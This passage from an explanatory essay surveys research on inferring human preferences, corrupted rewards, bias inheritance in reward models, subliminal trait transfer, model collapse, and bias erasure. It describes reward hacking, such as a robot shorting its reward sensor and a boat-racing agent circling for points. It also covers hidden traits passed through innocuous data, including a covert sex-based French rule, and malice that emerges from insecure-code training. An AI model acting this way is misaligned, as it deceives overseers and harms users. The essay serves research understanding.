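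Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, adding the same constant to every reward is harmless because it doesn't change anyone's choices. Watching people in enough different environments would resolve most of the other ambiguities if people always chose optimally. But the ambiguity between what people want and what they do by mistake is harmful, and watching them in more environments doesn't resolve it.

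It also appears in current work on language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and decision errors together to the choices language models make in games. Including both improves the predictions, but the paper notes that this "does not establish a unique separation" between them.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

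Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner cannot infer the right objective from people just by preferring simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does. That preference is the usual way around no-free-lunch results.

Suppose the shortest description of what a person would do in every situation takes a million bits, and a short instruction such as "apply this planner to this reward" takes 50. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, together with that instruction, describe it completely, so the planner and reward must take at least 999,950 bits. The "wants nothing" reading consists of the million-bit description, an instruction to output that behaviour whatever the reward is, and a reward of zero, so it takes hardly more than a million bits. The other two readings are almost as short, because they can define the reward in terms of whatever the person does. All three are therefore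 within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible explanation.

A sensible interpretation of the person's behaviour probably takes longer to describe. The person might like cake but eat more of it than they would wish when it is on the table, and the description would have to include how much more. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and errors would need a figure for every such bias, and choosing those figures requires judgements that the person's behaviour does not determine.

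They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since a precise definition of "sensible" would already solve the problem. The conjecture could be wrong, because if brains work by applying a biased planner to a reward, that pair may be the shortest description of the behaviour. Even then, reversing the reward and making the planner aim for the opposite of what it is given would produce exactly the same behaviour, with a description of almost the same length. Under Solomonoff's rule, a difference of only ten bits would make the shorter description about a thousand times more probable, but which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

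The result depends partly on the programming language. Somebody could design one in which the program "0" outputs the sensible reading, which would make that reading the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic steps, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both, have short programs. This restriction is fair because nobody could design such a language without already knowing which reading is sensible.

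Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not penalise the "wants nothing" reading, because its program only has to run the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings in the table, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as the reading that a person wants nothing on some days and wants exactly what they do on other days.

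Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation cannot supply these premises, a point they connect with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The essay *Normative assumptions* mentions one candidate, which is that regret reliably indicates a mistake. Under that assumption, someone who eats cake every day and regrets it every evening does not want so much cake. But people can also feel guilty about things that are good for them, and their behaviour would look the same in either case.

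Another possibility is to examine the reasoning behind a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but seeing whether her reasoning used the cards or his manner would distinguish them. This approach needs assumptions too, because somebody would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards.

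### When the reward itself is corrupted

A system that cannot tell what people want may do badly no matter how cautiously it acts. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a system that receives rewards directly, when some of those rewards may be false. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. In a real example, a program playing a boat-racing game scored points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

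They measure failure by regret, the difference between the true reward that a system collects and the most it could have collected. If every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, then for any policy π,

$$\text{worst regret of }\pi\;\ge\;\tfrac12\times\text{worst regret of any policy}$$

Suppose the robot spends ten minutes moving between a kitchen and a shower, and its sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Each minute in the shower is worth one point if the sensor is right, and each minute in the kitchen is worth one point if the sensor has the two rooms reversed. The readings are identical in both cases, so the robot must behave the same way in both. If it spends k minutes in the shower, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. The larger of these is at least 5, half the maximum possible regret of 10. The general proof pairs every possible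 world with a mirror image in the same way.

This is a bound on the worst case, and few people would expect a sensor to reverse everything. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an easier case, in which at most q places are corrupt, the robot can go anywhere and stay there, and most places offer a decent reward. Even then, regret can come close to the maximum. With ten suspect rooms, two of which may be corrupt, the robot can lose up to 0.9 points a minute out of a possible 1. It settles in the room that looks best, which may be worthless, while the room with the lowest reading may be the best. A robot that stays uncertain about the true reward and treats the readings only as evidence can fail just as badly, because it has no way to know which rooms are corrupt.

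The problem is that the robot learns about each room only while it is there, so no other evidence challenges a false reading. Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, in which a system in one place also receives judgements of other places. These might come from a supervisor's choices, from stories, or from a person who occasionally evaluates a situation with care. Suppose there are three rooms, only the kitchen has any real value, and the shower is corrupt:

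| Where the robot is | Value reported for the kitchen | Value reported for the hall | Value reported for the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary feedback, the robot would see only each room's report on itself, which is 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower, so the kitchen and the shower would look equally good. Given all nine reports and the fact that at most one room is corrupt, it can recover the true values by taking the majority of the three reports on each room.

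A system can learn the true reward in a finite expected time if it can travel between all the states, at most q of them are corrupt, and it can judge each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, two reports are enough if they agree, since they cannot both be wrong. If they disagree, the system needs a third. Once it has learned the true reward, its average regret falls towards zero.

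Someone must supply the value of q, and relying on the majority does not help if most reports share the same error. Decoupled feedback therefore suits faulty sensors better than biased people. A broken sensor in the shower does not affect the reports the robot receives in the kitchen, but judges who prefer confident answers will prefer them whenever and wherever they are asked. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions. Without any assumptions, even a robot with decoupled feedback cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every report is wrong in a consistent way.

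They also consider limiting the damage without finding the corruption, by having the agent choose at random among highly rated options instead of always taking the highest. If 100 rooms look excellent and five of them are corrupt, an agent choosing at random picks a corrupt room only 5% of the time, whereas the highest reading could easily come from one of the five.

### How wrong a model of people can be

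In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether designers who make a nearly correct assumption about human error will infer a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the correct one is of very little use.

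Some mistakes in the model are harmless. If the cake-eater's β is really 2 and the system assumes 1, it will estimate that cake is one point better than fruit when the difference is half a point. It will double every other difference too, so the ranking will still be right.

Other mistakes matter however small they are. One is the discount rate, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes later. Suppose cake brings pleasure today and a stomach ache tomorrow, and the person counts tomorrow at 95% of today. The system assumes 90%. From the 73% of days with cake, it infers that cake is one point better than fruit overall, so it looks for values that satisfy

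$$\text{pleasure}-0.90\times\text{ache}=1$$

If the system assumed a discount rate of 90%, a pleasure of 100 and an ache of 110 would fit the behaviour. But at the person's real rate of 95%, cake would then be worth 100 − 104.5 = −4.5, which is less than fruit. Somebody who corrected the discount rate but kept the inferred reward would deny cake to a person who prefers it. If the system had assumed 94.9%, a pleasure of 9,491 and an ache of 10,000 would fit, and cake would be worth −9 at the real rate. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. The same is true of any error about what people's actions lead to. The first calculation would be the same if the ache came at once but only on 95% of occasions, and the system believed it came on 90%.

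Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. If someone chooses cake 50.1% of the time, a slight miscount could make it 49.9% and reverse the inferred preference. That mistake would do the person little harm, but they show that the problem remains even when the system rules out very weak preferences.

These are worst cases, and a stomach ache of 10,000 points is implausible. If the system knew that the ache was never worse than 10 points, then even with the 90% figure it would correctly rank cake above fruit, by at least half a point. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards like this, but warn that the true reward must still be among them. There is also some evidence that ordinary cases are less severe. They cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the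 inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors. So improving the model is worthwhile, although an imperfect model, however accurate, comes with no general guarantee.

Even a perfect model leaves some ambiguity. With the right discount rate of 95%, cake is one point better than fruit whether its pleasure is 20 and its ache 20, or its pleasure is 96 and its ache 100. The difference does not matter while cake causes aches, but if a new recipe removed the ache, the system could not determine whether the cake justified a trip worth −50 points to the person. Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is harmless under the standard models if the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that nothing guarantees the reward will carry over to a new one.

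Preference tuning also depends on a model of people. Developers usually assume that a judge chooses between two answers by the same formula as the cake-eater, with the reward model's score as the value. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this misdescribes how people judge reasoning steps. It proposes that people compare a step with the best that could have been done and consider how things might have turned out. They may therefore prefer a sound step that happened to lead nowhere over a reckless one that happened to succeed. A reward model trained on the assumption that they judge results would then attribute good results to the sound step.

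A deeper objection is that there may be no fixed reward to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people even approximately maximise anything, arguing that some values cannot be weighed on a single scale and that people construct many preferences as they go. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, asked 18 users which actions they wanted an assistant to take, and repeated some of the questions five months later. The users' new choices matched their old ones with a score of 0.672, where 1 would be perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had seen each user's history, predicted the old choices almost as well, with a score of 0.664. Some users had changed what they were looking for, including one who had become "interested in solutions, not new insights". For such users, predicting their earlier choices more accurately would not have been more helpful.

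### Whether people already share the missing assumptions

People routinely infer each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Spectators assume that a chess champion blundered if he loses his queen in a title match, but that he meant to lose it if he was playing his six-year-old daughter. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to people too. If so, a system might be able to use those assumptions instead of a complete theory of human error, and language models may have already learned many of them from human writing.

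The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) shows how a system could use a language model's assumptions about people to infer what they want. The language model generates possible wants and estimates how likely each action would be given each want. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer the wants from the person's actions. In tests with a simulated character choosing between restaurants, some of which might be closed, the method drew appropriate conclusions about the character's tastes. The language model's estimates serve as the planner,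 the model of how people choose actions, so any errors in them will distort the inferred preferences.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024 for such mistakes. First they asked the models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a half chance of $10. A perfectly rational gambler, in the simplest sense, would always take the option with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's choices. When they asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to people's actual choices.

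They then tested the reverse inference. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the options were electric shocks.

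This supports the reply in one respect, because the language model inferred preferences from choices much as people do. But people also treat others as more rational than they are. In the original experiment with sweets, people's inferences correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes nearly rational choices. A system that made the same assumption would tend to mistake systematic errors for preferences. For instance, people often overpay for a ticket that offers a small chance of a large prize, and the system might infer that they value the ticket for some other reason. A system therefore can't recover what people want just by matching their judgements of one another.

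Newer models may have the same tendency, though the evidence is less direct. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering default to maximising expected gains when they choose for themselves, but this does not show how they predict people will choose. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences determine what to do and when they leave it open. An assistant built on one of these models might make a purchase the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

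## How biases pass from one stage of training to the next

A language model gets most of its assumptions about people from the text it first learned to predict. Later training usually adjusts these assumptions instead of replacing them, and the mathematics of preference tuning explains why.

As in the earlier example with three answers, the ideal result of preference tuning depends on each answer's starting probability as well as its reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it as

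$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the starting model, and Z_x rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In this version β is one divided by the penalty strength used earlier, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. A factor based on the reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer, so any advantage an answer had in the starting model carries over into the tuned model.

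Suppose the starting model can give only two answers to a question and is ten times likelier to give the first. With β at 1, the first answer keeps its lead until the second one's reward is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3. Under the usual assumption about how judges choose, a difference in reward corresponds to a rate at which they prefer the better answer:

| Second answer's advantage in reward | How often judges prefer it | How often the tuned model gives it |
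|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 2.3 | 91% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 91% |

If judges prefer the second answer 73% of the time, the trained model therefore gives it 21% of the time. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. Enough coin tosses will outweigh a prior about the coin, but collecting more judgements does not outweigh the starting model's bias toward the first answer, because it measures the judges' preference more precisely without making it stronger.

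Developers can weaken the penalty. If β is 10, a reward advantage of 0.23 is enough to make the initially less likely answer as likely as the other. But stronger optimisation also exploits the reward model's mistakes, and no reward can increase the probability of an answer that starts at zero.

### Reward models have a starting point too

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to score answers, so it can bring biases of its own. Christian and colleagues looked for such biases in ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored words from psychologists' word lists as answers. Some of the words concern agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and others communion, meaning relationships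 ("love", "family").

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. On average, the ten best-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In one pair that a single developer trained on the same judgements, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

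Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assigned to these words before any preference tuning. They also compared the later, instruction-trained versions, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, in 21 pairings. "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was in every pairing, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

To test whether enough comparisons between answers would remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The difference was largest at the start, shrank during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. Models trained on more comparisons ended closer together, and mitigating the difference took about 100,000 comparisons.

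Two other results suggest that training on 100,000 pairs will not always remove the differences between models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the others after training on about that many pairs. A Llama model and a Gemma model from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. This second result is weaker evidence about how much data is needed, because the training method deliberately preserved the models' ability to generate text and may have preserved their biases too.

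The controlled experiments used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and measured only agency and communion. One-word answers also limit the questions researchers can ask, although earlier work with longer answers found similar patterns. Christian and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study of how language models trade off values, in which the differences between base models also narrowed during training but did not disappear.

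Nobody can say whether "Love" or "Freedom" is the correct answer, so neither reward model has made a mistake here. But their scores depended on the base models they were built from, so training had not overcome the bias. A developer who tunes a Llama model with a Llama-based reward model may also introduce the same bias twice, once through the base model (π_base) and once through the reward (r).

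### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student will copy a bias that is visible in those outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that it can also pick up traits that are not visible in them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

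The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recount, the preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change d, and let J describe how much each output changes when each parameter does. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by about ηJᵀJd. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

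$$d^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\,d\big)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher on this step, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's training has changed the outputs at all. This holds whatever the inputs are about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a first step near the shared starting point, and that later steps may move the student in other directions.

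A simple experiment with handwritten digits shows this effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher model that learns to classify digits but also has some extra outputs that are not trained on any labels. A student model learns to reproduce only those extra outputs, on pictures of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a repetition of the experiment in which students that had never trained on digits classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

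In language models, the signal seems to be a consistent shift in the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher model to love an animal shifts its activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. The student learns to make the same shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. Some preferences never passed on, including those for four animals whose directions didn't affect the model's answers when the researchers added them directly. This account also explains why using different base models hinders transfer, since each represents the same idea with a different direction.

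Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher had generated. The student gave French answers to 23.5% of questions with women's names and to none with men's names. Such a student treats people differently by sex, yet someone inspecting its training data would find only numbers. In another experiment, a teacher skilled at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%.

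These students learned less than their teachers had, and some of the experiments needed favourable conditions. In the French rule experiment, for example, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number, which carry more information than the text alone.

The effect also disappears easily. Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a kind of further training that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that animal preferences passed best when the addition was of medium size, and did not pass with full training, which changes all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full training. The standing instructions given to the student mattered too. One student mentioned wolves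 in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those from its training, but in only 13% when Nief and colleagues left them out.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using the company's service for further training. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply. In practice, teacher and student models often share a base model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that learned from two teachers, one of which was dedicated to safety and came from Beam's own base model.

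Ordinary text can carry a bias between model families, so using a different base model is not a complete defence. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work in which a biased teacher model wrote answers to open-ended requests, and researchers then deleted every mention of the bias. The remaining text still passed the bias between families such as Gemma and GPT. Filters did not reliably remove it, even when the researchers specified what to look for. Numbers seem to carry a signal that only models closely related to the teacher can use, whereas prose also carries hints of meaning that other models can pick up.

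### When models train on their own text

Repeated training on machine-written text can also make a model lose rare cases. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Somebody rolls a fair die ten times, gets no twos, and makes a new die that matches those rolls. The new die can never land on two, and neither can any die made from its rolls. With ten rolls, a given number fails to appear about one time in six. Similarly, if 1% of writers use a certain dialect, a random sample of 100 texts will miss it 37% of the time.

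Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that if this continues forever, with each generation learning only from a fixed number of samples from the one before, the output ends up always the same. The chance that any particular kind of text is the survivor equals its original share, so the dialect would have a 99% chance of dying out and a 1% chance of replacing everything else. They called the process model collapse. In an experiment with a small Meta language model, quality fell over successive generations, but it fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

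The theorem depends on throwing the old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if each generation's text joins the earlier data. For a simple linear model, discarding old data makes the error caused by noise grow in proportion to the number of rounds n. Keeping everything limits it to the first round's error multiplied by

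$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\;<\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and less than 1.64 times in the second. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. But rare cases can still be lost even when the average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained face generators and kept all the data, later generations still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

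Researchers disagree about whether keeping old data prevents model collapse or only delays it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute part of the dispute to terminology, since they counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. For example, two groups looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic versions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat and may harm marginalised groups most.

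The kind of text a model is asked to write also matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models on web text, machine-written text and mixtures of the two. Models trained on a single round of rephrased web pages showed no sign of collapse, and models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds original ones reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from a few keywords or an outline did notably worse. A rephrased page still gets its subject from a person, which may be why it preserves more of the original variety.

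Social biases can grow before a model loses its general abilities. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, the model completed the biographies from their opening words and was trained on its own completions. After each round they tested whether it recognised people's professions equally well for men and women. Their index of the difference rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 42.1% to 42.0%. After five rounds the index was 19.4. The gaps grew along existing stereotypes, favouring women for nurses and men for professors.

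Proskurina and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text using each round's own training text. The improvement they emphasise across the rounds is therefore misleading, because machine-written text is easier to predict. The model's knowledge score, by contrast, had fallen to 32.1% by the fifth round. In a second version, where the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples, the index rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5 as the model became worse at the task overall. The first round is therefore their best evidence, and it comes from one model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than current chatbots.

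### Filtering the training text

Developers can first try to stop a bias in the text that the base model learns from. They run automated filters over the text and delete or edit whatever the filters catch. Beam's developers, for example, removed sexual material and sensitive personal information. Filtering can work well when the aim is to keep a model from learning about a topic. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which rigorous filtering left models with very little knowledge of chosen technical topics.

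Attitudes are harder to filter out than facts. The same paper tested whether models behave worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. Removing such text helped less than adding invented documents about well-behaved AI. Some bad examples may be useful, since the paper also cites evidence that models need to be trained on toxic text to recognise it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies filters that act on single words and word fragments, suggests that its results for dangerous knowledge probably extend to bad behaviour, but does not test this.

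A model can also develop bad behaviour that its training data doesn't describe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can combine harmless things they have learned into something unsafe, even if every training document is safe.

Social bias is also hard to filter out, because it often lies in the proportions of the training data. If 900 of 1,000 nurses' biographies describe women, each biography may still be accurate and inoffensive, so a filter for harmful documents will keep them all. Reweighting the biographies can change the proportions, but someone has to decide what the proportions should be.

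### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes training data teach an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, leave such data unchanged and add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and they wanted GPT-4.1 to learn only the capitals. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example during training and left it out afterwards. The trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

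They attribute this to the instruction making the trait unsurprising. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The loss on a Spanish answer is then 6.6 bits without the instruction but only 0.15 bits with it. With the instruction, training has little to correct, so it puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

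Inoculation also worked on a more serious problem, which is that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The model still learned to write the flawed code, but the malice largely disappeared from other conversations. The same sentence worked with two other sets of training data. They also report early signs that inoculation can block subliminal learning.

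The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar instruction about writing code, which did not mention the flaws, had no such effect. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the trait before training. Instructions can therefore be compared without training a model on each one, but some traits are hard to bring out. In the tests in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), models often failed to give bad medical advice when instructed to, possibly because they refused, and instructions only weakly produced traits that had been chosen because prompts cannot elicit them. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting skill may be another such case, since they found no instruction that matched what the student had learned from unrelated text.

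Inoculation can suppress too much or too little. In the GPT-4.1 test, the instruction about Spanish also made the model learn the capitals less well. The inoculated code-writing model was no longer malicious by default, but it still became malicious when told "You write insecure code", an instruction it had never seen in training.

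## Removing a bias from a trained model

If filtering and inoculation fail to keep a bias out of a model, developers can try to remove it afterwards. Researchers met many of the difficulties of doing this years ago with word embeddings, which are simpler than today's language models. An embedding represents each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. For instance, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

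In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular word embedding, which represents each word as 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. The arithmetic that correctly completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They used a program to generate 150 analogies, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon", and showed each to ten people. For 29 of them, at least five of the ten people saw a gender stereotype.

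### Subtracting a gender direction

To find where the embedding stored gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the main direction in which the members of each pair differ. Call this direction g, with length 1. For a word with vector w, the product w·g measures how far the word leans towards the female end. They subtracted that part from every word that should be neutral, then rescaled the rest to length 1:

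$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for some other aspect of how people use the word. Let "she" be (1, 0), "he" (−1, 0), "receptionist" (0.6, 0.8) and "captain" (−0.8, −0.6). For "receptionist", w·g is 0.6. Subtracting (0.6, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). In the same way, "captain" becomes (0, −1). Both words are now equally far from "she" and "he".

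But the two words are still at opposite ends of the second scale. If most words stereotyped as female have a positive second number, and most stereotyped as male have a negative one, anybody can still use that number to sort most of them by gender.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in the real embedding. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the correction, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard program sorted these 1,000 words into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words identified the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the correction. With another method, which trained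 the embedding to keep gender in a single number that users could then drop, the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

The subtraction changed how each word related to "he" and "she" but hardly changed how the words related to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Bolukbasi and colleagues called this kind of association indirect bias, and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They also warned that words with the same stereotype can be similar for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. Some of the associations Gonen and Goldberg recovered must have good reasons too, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. But they were still right to worry that a program that learns from old hiring decisions could use the remaining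 pattern to favour men, even if every word on a résumé is equally close to "he" and "she".

### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods come with proofs. Linear classifiers base their predictions on a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. This holds for all convex losses, including squared error and the usual loss for language models. With such a loss, replacing each person's vector with their group's average never raises a linear classifier's loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then has the same input for everybody, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

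The method makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that brings the averages together:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\bar x)$$

Here x̄ is the overall average, W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This method is more thorough than subtracting the difference between "she" and "he". If someone labelled the words in the two-number example by stereotype, it would remove the difference between the groups' averages on both numbers.

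A classifier can sometimes tell two groups apart even when their averages are equal. Suppose that half of the women score −1 on some scale and half score +1, while all the men score 0. Both averages are zero, so the method has nothing to remove, but a classifier that checks whether a score is far from zero separates the groups perfectly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser and may fail on new data.

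He and colleagues also prove that erasure can conflict with the task the model is for. Their example is a set of chest X-rays that hospitals share for detecting collapsed lungs. The X-rays also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which the hospitals want to keep private. Suppose a model's score averages m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without one. The average scores of patients with and without a tube then differ by

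$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,(m_1-m_0)$$

This is zero only if tubes are unrelated to collapsed lungs or the score is useless for finding them.

For example, suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one, and that the score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Patients with a tube then average 0.8 and the others 0.2. An eraser could equalise the averages by subtracting 0.6 from the score of every patient with a tube. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube would then score 0.4 and those without would score 1, so anyone who knew the diagnosis could tell from the score whether the patient had a tube. Diagnosis would also become harder, because a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube would score only 0.4 more than a patient with neither.

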